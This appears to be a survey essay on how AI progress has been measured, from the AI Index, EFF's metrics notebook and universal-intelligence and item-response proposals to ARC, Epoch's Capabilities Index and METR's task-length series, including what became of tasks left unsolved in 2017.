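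SAT solving and theorem proving returned with new analyses designed for changing problem sets. Lars Kotthoff ran 15 solvers from the 2016 to 2020 contests on the 400 problems from 2020, using the same hardware. The best solvers barely improved from 2016 to 2018 but got much better over the next two years. For theorem proving, the editors stopped using tractability, which could fall when a useful new prover appeared, and instead tracked the share of problems that at least one system had solved. This share rose steadily from 1997 and reached 49.2 percent of the more than 23,000 problems in TPTP by 2020, though progress had slowed after 2015.

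### Training time and cost

The AI Index also tracked how quickly developers could train an ImageNet system to a high accuracy, but each edition that covered this used a different data source. In the 2018 edition, Shoham and colleagues took training times from research papers and found that they had fallen 16-fold in 17 months, to 3.7 minutes in November 2018. The 2019 edition used times on rented computers, which fell from about three hours to 88 seconds, but the 88-second result used an accuracy target based on one guess per photograph, while the earlier results allowed five. The 2021 edition switched to results from MLPerf, an industry contest, starting with a time of 6.2 minutes in December 2018. Joining the 2018 and 2021 charts would therefore make training appear to have suddenly slowed.

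The 2021 series at least reports how much hardware was used. Training time fell about eightfold, from 6.2 minutes to 47 seconds, while the number of special-purpose chips rose just over sixfold, from 640 to 4,096, so most of the speedup came from using more chips. The chips had also changed, so the rest can't be credited to better algorithms.

The 2019 and 2021 editions of the AI Index took their cost series from the same source but started with different entries, both from October 2017. The 2019 edition started at $2,323, and the best result a year later was about $12, a drop of more than 99 percent. The 2021 edition started at about $1,100 and described the fall to $7.43 as 150-fold. Measured from $2,323, the fall would have been more than 300-fold.

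### The list of human-level milestones

Each of the first three editions listed occasions when AI had matched or beaten people. The list avoids the problem of changing tests because it records only a date for each occasion. The 2018 list begins with Othello in the 1980s and includes checkers in 1995, chess in 1997, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and Go in 2016. That edition added two video games, prostate cancer grading and Chinese-to-English translation.

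The entries set very different standards for human level:

- In checkers and chess, a program beat the world champion.
- In the video game Dota 2, OpenAI's system beat amateur teams under restricted rules, and the list noted that it had lost to professionals.
- In skin cancer classification, a system did about as well as 21 dermatologists.
- In prostate cancer grading, a Google system was right 70 percent of the time, while the average pathologist in the study was right 61 percent of the time. Of ten high-performing pathologists, two were at least as accurate as the system.
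- On Switchboard, systems came within close range of professional transcribers.
- On Atari games, a system matched people in most of 49 games but was far behind in some, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Shoham and colleagues warned readers "not to over-interpret these results", because the tasks were highly specific and success on one was not evidence of success on others. The warning suits most entries, but readers can't tell from it which ones rest on a close comparison or a small group of people. Counting the entries by year would also be misleading, because the editors had no fixed list of tasks and added achievements as they noticed them.

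The list could also go out of date. The 2019 edition still described OpenAI's Dota 2 system as unable to beat a professional team, although it had beaten the world champions that April. Another addition, DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold, was listed without a human score. It was a major advance on earlier programs but didn't fit well in a list of human-level achievements.

### The Vibrancy Index measured activity

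The first reports also had a single summary number, the AI Vibrancy Index. Its name could suggest a measure of AI's abilities, but it averaged three counts of activity: published AI papers, enrolment in introductory university courses on AI and machine learning, and venture capital investment in AI start-ups. Each count was divided by its 2010 value, so

Vibrancy = (papers + enrolment + investment) / 3

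where all three started at 1 in 2010.

The three parts have equal weights, but parts that grow faster have more influence on the index. If papers double, enrolment grows 5-fold and investment grows 14-fold, the index is 7, and investment supplies two thirds of it. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three factors multiplied together, would be 5.2. Shoham and colleagues acknowledged that investment drove most of the rise and invited readers to download the data and choose their own weights.

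The enrolment data also changed, from Stanford alone in the 2017 version to several US universities in the 2018 version. A more basic limitation is that a rise in the index shows growing interest in AI, which may follow better systems, expected improvements or fashion. The index could have risen even if every benchmark score had stayed flat after 2010. Stanford still uses the name for its Global Vibrancy Tool.

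### Criticism from inside and outside

The AI Index recognised that its charts favoured tasks on which AI had done well. In 2019 it asked how anyone could measure tasks with no progress, and noted that many measures exist only because developers can already solve part of the task. This makes the overall picture too optimistic. Tasks that systems fail completely produce no curve, and tests with large yearly gains are the most likely to attract contests and leaderboards.

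Two series in the same edition partly corrected for this. For ActivityNet, the AI Index listed the activities that systems found hardest and those on which they had improved least. It also included Omniglot, a test of learning new handwritten characters from very few examples. In three years, systems had improved notably at recognising a character after seeing it once, but much less at the four other tasks, which included drawing new examples and inventing new characters. Omniglot's author, Brenden Lake, said that no single number could summarise progress on it. Omniglot had no official leaderboard, and it was one of the series that the AI Index later dropped.

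The editors also invited criticism. In the 2018 edition, Francesca Rossi of IBM asked for measures of common sense, conversation and cooperation between people and machines. Rodney Brooks of MIT objected to the count of industrial robots because most contained little or no AI, and suggested counting drones and robot vacuum cleaners instead. Shoham and colleagues conceded in their notes that they could not tell how many industrial robots used AI, but they kept the series. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales wanted figures on government spending and military use.

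An opinion piece in the trade publication SupplyChainBrain made the more basic objection to the first report that current methods relied on brute-force computing and large amounts of data and did not deserve to be called intelligent. This criticizes the name more than the measurements, since an error rate is the same whatever people call the system. The point about data was fair, though, and the separate ImageNet curves for systems with extra training data later addressed part of it.

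### How the 2025 and 2026 editions treat saturated tests

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) names a new set of saturated benchmarks: MMLU (broad knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). It also notes that researchers kept proposing harder ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that tests meant to last for years were saturated within months. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions designed to be hard for AI, the leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year.

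The 2026 edition does not drop every saturated series. Its main chart still includes ImageNet, VQA, SQuAD 2.0 and SuperGLUE beside much newer tests of programming and computer use. To fit them on one scale, Stanford HAI divides each year's best score by the human baseline. These are the results of applying that rule to the scores in the 2021 edition:

| Benchmark | Best score | Human baseline | Scaled score | Highest possible |
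|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, five guesses | 98.8 | 94.9 | 104% | 105% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 93.0 | 89.5 | 104% | 112% |
| SuperGLUE | 90.3 | 89.8 | 101% | 111% |
| VQA | 76.4 | 80.8 | 95% | 124% |

The scale shows clearly when systems passed each human baseline, but not how much better than people they are. On ImageNet, the system made less than a quarter as many errors as the human annotator, but its scaled score was only 104 percent. The ImageNet curve also has to flatten just above 100 percent, because a perfect score would be only 105.

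In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI also covers faulty benchmark questions, citing a review of nine benchmarks with invalid-question rates from 2 percent on MMLU's mathematics questions to 42 percent on GSM8K. But the chart labels these figures "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. If it means that here, the share of faulty questions across all of GSM8K is probably much lower than 42 percent.

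One alternative to fixed questions is the Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The votes produce chess-style ratings with no maximum. In March 2026, the best models from four companies were within 22 points of one another. Under the Elo formula, the first should beat the fourth only 53 percent of the time. Stanford HAI cites evidence that companies can raise their ratings by testing several private versions of a model or training on Arena-style data, much as chess programmers once prepared openings against particular rivals.

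## What did early theories say should be measured?

Most early records plotted the best score on a test against time. Between 2007 and 2019 several researchers argued that this left out too much. Some wanted to record how much computing, data and human work each result had used. Others wanted to measure abilities general enough to be tracked across different tests, so that replacing a test would disrupt the record less.

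### Brundage's inputs and outputs

Surveys of AI researchers usually asked when AI would reach human level, and tests measured how good systems were at one moment. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) wanted a model that also explained what drove progress, so that people could extrapolate from it. Its inputs would be hardware, training data, the human work of fitting a system to a task, and research effort, perhaps counted in years of work adjusted for quality. Its outputs would be the level and speed of performance.

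The inputs affect one another. Faster hardware lets a given algorithm perform better, and better software can spread the work over more machines. Faster hardware also lets researchers run more experiments, which helps them find better algorithms. Comparing old and new programs on one machine, as in Grace's domains, counts the gain from those experiments entirely as algorithmic progress.

Brundage also preferred the plural "states of the art." The best vision system on a home computer and the best on a huge cluster set different records, and either may be the right one to track, depending on the question.

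Brundage's main example was DQN, a DeepMind system that learned to play Atari games from the picture on the screen. The researchers did not adjust its settings for each game or tell it which parts of the picture mattered. If another system had needed weeks of expert adjustment per game to get the same scores, he would have counted it as less progress, even though a table of scores would show the two as equal.

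The model had no equations, and Brundage did not fit it to any data. Fitting it would have required historical figures for every input on every task, including some inputs that people had described only in words, as well as publication counts and funding amounts.

### What a score cost

Three years later, Brundage and five colleagues checked how many of those figures papers reported. Their paper, *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues, 2018), listed eight resources that go into an AI system: data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human effort, computing, network use and time. They then looked for these in the papers behind 20 entries on Atari games, most from EFF's notebook. Three entries had full figures for computing, two had an account of the human effort, and none had details of the hardware.

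There is no standard way to weigh one resource against another, so the team compared systems by their Pareto front. A system is on the front if no other system is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. For the AlphaGo series, they used three measures: Elo rating, amount of computing, and reliance on human players. They converted different chips into one unit, counting one of Google's second-generation AI chips as about 36 graphics processors or 180 ordinary processors.

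AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero were on the front. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui, was not, because AlphaGo Zero was stronger, needed less computing and learned from no human games. AlphaZero, which learned chess and shogi as well as Go, was also not on the front, but Martínez-Plumed and colleagues still called it a breakthrough because of its generality. The front did not reflect generality because it was not one of their three measures.

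Their measure of human input was also odd. They used the Elo rating of the players a version had learned from, which reflects how skilled those players were, not how much they contributed. Ten games by a champion would count as more human input than a million by amateurs.

For Atari games, the team plotted scores against computing. The front consisted of a method based on simulated evolution, a simple linear method from the benchmark's early years, and versions of a system called Reactor. Other systems had long since outscored the linear method, but it stayed on the front because it used so little computing. A curve of best scores would have dropped it. The computing figures are rough because the team often had to guess them from the type of method or from comparisons in later papers.

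Early theories also separated the cost of developing a system from the cost of each use. Early speech recognisers needed hours of adjustment for every new user, and later ones needed none. Suppose two systems have the same error rate, but one costs $1,000 to develop and $10 per user, while the other costs $5,000 to develop and $1 per user. The second is cheaper overall once there are more than 444 users.

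### Tasks and abilities

José Hernández-Orallo, a co-author of that paper, had a more basic objection to existing records. In *AI Evaluation* (2014), he distinguished tests of tasks from tests of abilities, and he developed the argument in a journal article, *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (2016). Driving, for example, is a task that requires spatial ability. Many other tasks require it too, and it isn't enough on its own to drive a car. Task tests suit a system built for one job, but a household robot or a personal assistant has to cope with jobs its designers did not foresee, so its users need to know about its abilities.

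The obvious way to get from tasks to abilities is to add up scores on many tasks:

Total = Σ p(task) × score(task)

where *p* is the weight given to each task. Hernández-Orallo gave several reasons why this total doesn't measure an ability. The scores may be in different units. If one test runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10,000, the second decides the total. Rescaling fixes that, but somebody still has to choose the tasks and the weights. Developers also build what they know about a public set of tests into their systems, so that the total partly measures the developers. In the extreme case a program can use what he called the "big switch": it recognises which problem it has been given and runs a ready-made solution for that problem. Adding tasks to the list makes such a program longer but no more able to handle a new one.

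In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that took twelve IQ tests. Its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5 and averaged 96, close to the human average of about 100. The program had separate routines for types of question that Sanghi and Dowe had seen beforehand, and they were clear that it was not intelligent, but the average score could not show either of these things.

In 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed giving machines new IQ tests with types of questions their programmers had never seen. Hernández-Orallo agreed that keeping the questions secret would help, but expected the testers to keep replacing questions that machines had learned to answer. He also doubted that a question measures the same ability in a machine as in a person. People with fast reactions tend to do slightly better on intelligence tests, but there is no reason to expect the same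 of computers.

His own earlier alternative was to generate questions by a formal rule and calculate their difficulty from it. For example, finding the next letter after a, d, g, j has a calculated complexity of 9. People found questions with higher calculated complexity harder. But the questions looked much like those in ordinary IQ tests, so the 2003 program undermined this approach too, at least as a test of general intelligence in machines.

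He suggested that contests keep earlier entrants in later editions, as chess lists kept old machines, though new entrants might specialise in beating the old ones.

Researchers still distinguish between tasks and abilities. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD, Hernández-Orallo proposed a list of 14 abilities for describing AI systems. *Just aware enough* (2026) applies the distinction to tests of awareness in machines.

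### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid choosing tasks at all by including every possible one. They started from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards, such as a game, a puzzle or a market. Their formula is

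Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum covers all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An agent's universal intelligence is thus the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all these environments, with each extra bit of complexity halving an environment's weight.

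There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people expect 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8, although a longer formula fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to define intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor.

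Legg and Hutter gave the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which does extremely well in one fairly complex environment but fails in nearly all others, so its universal intelligence is very low. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards would rank above it.

That ranking depends on the reference machine, the abstract computer whose programs define K. In an invented example, the only environments are chess and two simple games. Deep Blue gets a reward of 1 in chess and 0 in the simple games, and the simple learner gets 0 in chess and 0.6 in each simple game.

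| Reference machine | Chess | Game A | Game B | Deep Blue's total | Simple learner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits | 0.001 | 0.113 |
| With chess built in | 2 bits | 8 bits | 9 bits | 0.25 | 0.004 |

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the order of agents could change in this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents and simple reference machines. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect could be severe. For almost any agent whose strategy a computer could carry out, some choice of machine gives that agent nearly the highest possible score. Such a machine puts nearly all the weight on an environment that gives no further reward to an agent once it departs from the chosen strategy. Under such a choice, AIXI, the theoretical agent that the original measure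 ranks highest, can score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter called the measure "entirely subjective". Their machines are contrived, but nobody has found a natural one that everyone should use instead.

The other difficulty is that nobody can calculate the score. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires knowing which shorter programs would never finish running, and no general method can determine that.

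Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated the measure by sampling. They generated random programs in a tiny programming language, used each as an environment, and averaged the agent's rewards. Short programs come up more often, so the average already gives simple environments more weight. They cut off any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond, and ran every program a second time with its rewards reversed so that an agent acting at random would average zero. They compared agents on the same sample, which reduces the effect of luck and works like a frozen problem set.

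Legg and Veness pointed out that the choice of language still matters, since a language that handles lists easily would favour agents that are good with lists. Hernández-Orallo added that many random environments don't separate good agents from bad ones, because every agent gets the same reward or soon gets stuck. Brundage thought the measure was poorly suited to economic questions, since a system can be profitable while coping with only a tiny share of possible environments.

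### Item response theory

School testers have a more modest way to separate ability from the choice of questions. Item response theory estimates how hard each question is and how able each test taker is from the same set of answers. In its two-parameter form, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

where θ is the test taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance is 50 percent. The other parameter, *a*, is the question's discrimination, or how sharply the chance rises with ability. Elo's formula has the same shape, with the opponent's rating in place of the difficulty and one fixed value of *a* for every game.

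Once the difficulties are known, systems that answered different questions can be compared. Take an old and a new set of questions, all with *a* = 1, and set the difficulty of the old ones to 0:

| System | Old questions | New questions | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking system | 50% | 12% | 0 |
| Old champion | 73% | – | 1 |
| New champion | – | 50% | 2 |

The linking system got 50 percent of the old questions right, so its ability is 0. It got 12 percent of the new questions right, so their difficulty is about 2. The new champion got half of the new questions right, so its ability is also about 2. It is ahead of the old champion despite its lower score, and should get about 88 percent on the old questions.

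The answer depends on the discrimination, *a*. If *a* were 2 for the new questions, the same 12 percent would put their difficulty at only 1, and the champions would be tied. To estimate *a*, someone has to run a second system on both sets.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo applied the method to Atari games in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018). They collected results for about 40 techniques on 49 games and counted a technique as successful on a game if it at least matched the human score. No technique succeeded on seven of the games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, and every technique succeeded on *Krull*. The method can't be fitted to a game where every technique has the same result, so they dropped these eight games, leaving 41.

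Stronger techniques were more likely to succeed on 37 of the 41 games. On the other four, discrimination was negative, meaning that weaker techniques were more likely to succeed. One was *Tennis*, where a player can avoid heavy losses by never serving. Success on *Tennis* would still raise a technique's average score, making it look stronger.

Ranking the techniques by estimated ability, though, gave almost the same order as ranking them by average score, probably because every technique had been tested on every game. Estimating ability is more useful when systems have taken different tests.

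Some of the estimates also look fragile. The highest discrimination was 58, which means the chance of success rises from 5 to 95 percent within a tenth of a unit of ability. Such a sharp boundary is hard to establish from forty techniques, many of them variants of DQN.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo also defined a measure of generality:

Generality = 1 / (sum of the variances of a system's scores at each level of difficulty)

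A system has high generality if it does well on all the easy games and badly on all the hard ones, and low generality if it does well on half the games at every level of difficulty, even if its average score is the same. On Atari, there was no clear relation between ability and generality (a correlation of −0.16), which suggests that the stronger techniques had not got ahead by specialising.

For contests that run over several years, they recommended estimating each problem's difficulty once, using those estimates to rate later entrants, and updating the estimates from time to time. Updating matters because the estimates depend on which entrants attempted the problems. An unchanged system's result can shift when the other entrants change, as with the difficulty ratings of theorem-proving problems. They suggested anchoring the scale with programs whose strength could be set in advance, much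 as the Go server CGOS did with GNU Go.

### Chollet's definition and ARC

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for, taking into account its experience, its prior knowledge and how different the new tasks are from what it has met before. Skill alone is a poor guide because developers can increase it with more training data or more programming. For example, if two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 100 practice games and the other after 10,000, they are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the first is more intelligent, as long as it didn't start with more built-in knowledge.

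Legg and Hutter had considered making computational efficiency part of their definition of intelligence and rejected it. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. Their disagreement with Chollet is smaller than it looks, since agents that learn from little experience also score higher on their measure, universal intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to it.

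Chollet's test, ARC, consists of puzzles in which a solver sees a few examples of one pattern of coloured squares turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new pattern. People find the puzzles easy. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers are little help.

Like the benchmarks it was meant to improve on, ARC has needed replacements. Developers beat the first version by using far more computing power, and its successor, ARC-AGI-2, was designed to resist this. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2's secret puzzles, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), though this result does not show what later models can do. Accuracy is also an incomplete measure by Chollet's own standard. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more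 than 1,000.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) therefore changed both the tasks and the metric. A system's score now depends on how many actions it needs to solve an unfamiliar environment. It beats the test if, on average across a secret set of environments, it needs no more actions than people do. This measure is closer to Chollet's definition, but it leaves out the computing a system does between actions. The new scores also can't continue the old series, because action counts and percentages of puzzles solved have no common unit.

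*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the more general worry that ARC may measure aptitude for only one kind of puzzle. Hernández-Orallo had made the same complaint about IQ tests.

### What the record keepers adopted

Record keepers only partly adopted the ideas about measuring the resources a system uses. The AI Index charted training time, cost and computing separately, so readers could not look up one system's score, data and computing together. None of the main records tracked the human effort Brundage had wanted to include. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), a workshop report, shows that concern about relying on a single metric had spread by then. Many participants distinguished gains on such a metric from meaningful progress on a task.

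None of the early records was based on universal intelligence or Chollet's definition. The AI Index's short-lived series on Omniglot, a handwritten-character test, came closest to measuring efficient learning. EFF grouped its metrics by problem but never combined them into estimates of ability.

Item response theory would have been the most help when tests changed, but it was the hardest to apply to the data that record keepers had. It requires each system's result on each item, while most papers and tables give one total per benchmark. Atari was an exception because it had a separate score for every game. In 2025, Ho and colleagues worked around the lack of item-level results by treating each benchmark as a single item.

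## What became of the tasks the early records left unsolved?

In August 2017, EFF's notebook marked 27 metrics as "not solved". Twelve were Atari games, and most of the others tested language. The table tracks nine tasks from that list, plus the school science exams that Eckersley and Nasser added a month later. A task counts as solved if a system passed the human score or, for the Hutter Prize, the notebook's target.

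| Task | Best score in the 2017 records | Later score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 259 | 8,666 (Agent57) | Solved, 2020 |
| The other unbeaten Atari games | 4,461 on *Alien* | 252,890 on *Alien* (Agent57) | Solved, 2020 |
| Hutter Prize text, bits per character | 1.27 | 0.93 (GPT-2, 2019) | Solved, 2017 |
| Children's Book Test, names / common nouns | 74.9% / 71.9% | 89.1% / 93.3% (GPT-2) | Solved by 2019 |
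| Questions about photographs (VQA 2.0) | 70.3% | 81.3% (Alibaba) | Solved, 2021 |
| School science, questions without diagrams | 61.3% | Over 90% (Aristo) | Solved, 2019 |
| English–German translation, BLEU | 26.4 | 35.0 (2018) | Replaced |
| Writing programs for game cards (card2code) | Under 25% | – | Replaced |
| Loebner Prize questions | 90.0% | – | Abandoned |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | About 49% | 86.4% (GPT-3, 2020) | Still open |

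In total, six tasks were solved, two were replaced, one was abandoned and one is still open. At least 16 of the original 27 metrics were solved, but 12 of those were for Atari games.

### Atari games

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to cross a room full of hazards and fetch a key before scoring any points, so a system that learns from its score gets almost no guidance at first. Nine of the notebook's 20 results for the game are zero. The best, from 2012, is 259, compared with the usual human reference score of 4,753.

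DeepMind's *Agent57* (2020) was the first system to beat the human reference scores on all 57 games in the standard set. It needed an enormous amount of practice. The follow-up paper, *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), compares it with a successor called MEME. Practice is counted in frames, the pictures that the console draws 60 times a second:

| Game | Human | Agent57, 1 billion frames | Agent57, 90 billion frames | MEME, 1 billion frames |
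|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alien* | 7,128 | 3,094 | 252,890 | 83,683 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 4,753 | 200 | 8,666 | 12,437 |
| *Skiing* | −4,337 | −25,261 | −4,289 | −3,273 |
| *Solaris* | 12,327 | 2,968 | 39,844 | 28,176 |

Ninety billion frames is about 47 years of continuous play, and one billion is about six months. After one billion frames, MEME was above the human score on all four games, while Agent57 was below it on all of them. A record of best scores would show that the games were solved in 2020, but not the large gain in efficiency that followed.

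Agent57 also only narrowly beat the human score on *Skiing*, where scores are negative because they count time taken. Its lead was 48 points, while its results varied by more than 600. MEME's lead of over 1,000 points, with almost no variation, is the first convincing win in the table.

### Predicting and understanding text

The notebook listed the Hutter Prize metric as solved by September 2017. In 2019, OpenAI's language model GPT-2 reached 0.93 bits per character on the same text, well within the range Shannon estimated for humans. The prize itself has stricter rules, which count the size of the decompression program as well as the compressed text. Its organisers moved to a text ten times as long in 2020 and were still paying winners in 2024.

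The Children's Book Test removes a word from a sentence in a children's story and offers ten words to fill the gap. People get about 82 percent right. GPT-2 got 89 percent of the names and 93 percent of the common nouns, without training on the test's own examples. OpenAI found that the huge collection of web pages used to train GPT-2 included one of the test books, *The Jungle Book*, so it reported scores on a different part of the benchmark. Those scores are not strictly comparable with the ones in the notebook, but GPT-2's lead over people is probably too large for the difference to matter.

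In LAMBADA, systems must also supply a missing word, but without a list of choices. It contains only passages whose last word people could guess from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. In Eckersley and Nasser's example, a man is being taught to take a photograph, and the missing word is "camera". The best systems of late 2016 got about 49 percent right. GPT-2 raised this to 63 percent, and GPT-3 raised it to 86 percent in 2020.

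LAMBADA is still open only in the sense that it has no generally accepted human score, so there is no clear point at which it counts as solved. Researchers still use it, but mostly to compare training methods on small models, not to find the limits of the best ones. Small models still make plenty of mistakes on it, so it can distinguish between them. *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026) used it to test a network design that passes its data through the same layers repeatedly, and *FlashOptim* (2026) used it to check a way of training with less memory.

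### Photographs and school exams

The notebook listed the first edition of VQA as unsolved, but the later results are for the second edition. The best scores stayed below the human score of 80.8 percent until August 2021, when a system from the Chinese company Alibaba reached 81.3 percent. That system would probably have scored even higher on the first edition, which was easier. Stanford's AI Index still charted VQA in 2026.

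The science exam scores came from Aristo, a system built by the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In 2017 it got 61.3 percent on elementary-school questions without diagrams and 57.9 percent on middle-school ones. Two years later it scored over 90 percent on the same type of question in New York's eighth-grade exam. The exams had different questions, but eighth grade is the end of middle school, so easier material is unlikely to explain a gain of more than 30 points.

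Aristo did much worse on questions with diagrams, scoring 36.3 and 34.3 percent in 2017. The 2019 result excluded these questions, so Aristo had solved only part of the exam. Researchers have since moved to the same institute's ARC questions, which are also text only. Both 2026 papers that used LAMBADA also used the easier ARC set.

### Translation, programs and conversation

The English–German series was out of date before EFF stopped updating it. Its best score on the 2014 news articles, 26.4 BLEU, came from a May 2017 paper. The notebook does not include the 28.4 that researchers at Google reported in June with the new Transformer design. The best score on those articles reached 35.0 in 2018.

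BLEU has no natural human level, because two good translators can choose different words, so no score on this series could have shown that translation was solved. The annual translation contest continued, and the 2014 articles gradually became a historical benchmark.

In Card2code, a system had to read the text on a card from *Magic: The Gathering* or *Hearthstone* and write the program that makes the card work in a computer version of the game. Eckersley and Nasser called writing programs from descriptions "a very unsolved problem". The main metric was the share of programs that matched the original code exactly, and the best systems of 2017 scored below 25% on the *Hearthstone* cards. Exact matching marks a correct program as wrong if it is written differently from the original. Later benchmarks such as HumanEval run the program and check what it does, which is a better test of whether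 the task was done.

The Loebner Prize was still unsolved when it held its last contest in 2019. Other researchers have since tested whether programs can pass as human. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted with a person and a program at the same time, and picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. The experiment used live conversations instead of a list of questions, so its result can't extend the old series.

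### How far back do the modern indices go?

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, starts in 2023. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, a page from 2026, describes scores for 264 models on 59 benchmarks. The method allows an earlier start, but in a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch's team said it had too few results for older models and that noisy estimates could be misleading. The team hoped to collect more data and extend the index to earlier years.

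The index's benchmarks go back further than its models. Ten of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list in the paper behind the index were released before 2020. The oldest is LAMBADA, from 2016, the only one that also appeared in EFF's notebook. The modern scale includes LAMBADA but not the systems first tested on it. The paper's main results use only data from 2023 onwards, and it uses a longer period as a check on the method.

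The scale's zero point is also an old benchmark, WinoGrande, a 2019 set of sentences that test whether the reader can work out what an ambiguous word refers to. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so the formula predicts that GPT-4 would get 83 percent on WinoGrande and GPT-5 would get 93 percent. The leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and another year at that rate after GPT-5 would add less than three percentage points. An old test can remain in the index, but it provides little information about the newest models.

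METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of software tasks that systems can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Its series starts in 2019 with GPT-2, at about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour in early 2025. METR had to write 66 very short tasks so that the older models could succeed at anything. Even so, only one system in the series dates from the period of the early records, and the series can't include chess programs or image classifiers because they can't attempt the tasks.

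Where the two modern series overlap, they largely agree. Ho and colleagues found that a model's score on their scale explained 85 percent of the variation in METR's measure (on a logarithmic scale). Both series suggest that progress sped up in 2024. On the combined scale, the yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units around April of that year, and in METR's data the doubling time for task length appears to have fallen from seven months to four. The acceleration on the combined scale is tentative, because the same method also found one an average of 38 percent of the time in simulations where progress was steady.

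### Old models on new tests

Researchers have also given old models newer tests. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) includes results for a version of GPT-2 on three benchmarks released after it: HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), PIQA (everyday physical knowledge) and TruthfulQA (avoiding common false beliefs). The fourth test, WSC, is an older set of puzzles about pronouns. The study compares GPT-2 with small models trained on text from up to 2020:

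| | HellaSwag | PIQA | TruthfulQA | WSC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 31.1% | 62.5% | 40.7% | 43.3% | 44.4% |
| Small model | 25.5% | 51.0% | 52.9% | 63.5% | 48.2% |
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | – | 50% | – |

The small model has the higher average, although it does no better than guessing on HellaSwag and PIQA. Its lead on TruthfulQA may come from having learned fewer common beliefs, and so fewer false ones to repeat. Its WSC score is also doubtful, because a second version trained on twice as much text got exactly the same scores on WSC and PIQA, which suggests that neither version was using the questions.

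Running old models on new tests is the most direct way to extend a record backwards, but this case shows that it can mislead when models score near the level of guessing. Their results then mostly reflect quirks of the test, so an index that used these four scores to link 2019 with later years could easily put the two models in the wrong order.

Few of the early systems could take a modern test. GPT-2 can attempt one because it accepts any text. DQN would have to be retrained for each new game, and an ImageNet classifier can only choose from its list of 1,000 labels. The notebook proposed a metric for breadth, which was to solve all its other solved problems "with a single system", but that metric never had any measurements.

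### What nobody was measuring in 2017

Several abilities that mattered by 2026 had no metric in the notebook. Its closest metric to software engineering was card2code, in which each program implements a single card. SWE-bench Verified, from 2024, tests whether a system can fix reported faults in existing software projects, and METR's longest tasks take people many hours. OSWorld, also from 2024, tests whether a system can operate an ordinary computer.

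Finding security bugs was on the notebook's list of problems but had no test. Cybench has provided one since 2024. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports signs that AI is finding software vulnerabilities at scale outside the laboratory, including a jump in disclosures after the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

The notebook listed chess as solved because specialised programs had long since beaten the best players. Epoch AI now gives chess puzzles to general-purpose models, which tests whether a system that wasn't built for chess can play it well.

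The notebook also listed problems that had no metrics, including learning from a single example and learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. A related problem still looks unsolved. In July 2026, Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether systems improve over repeated attempts, and found that the systems struggled to learn from experience.
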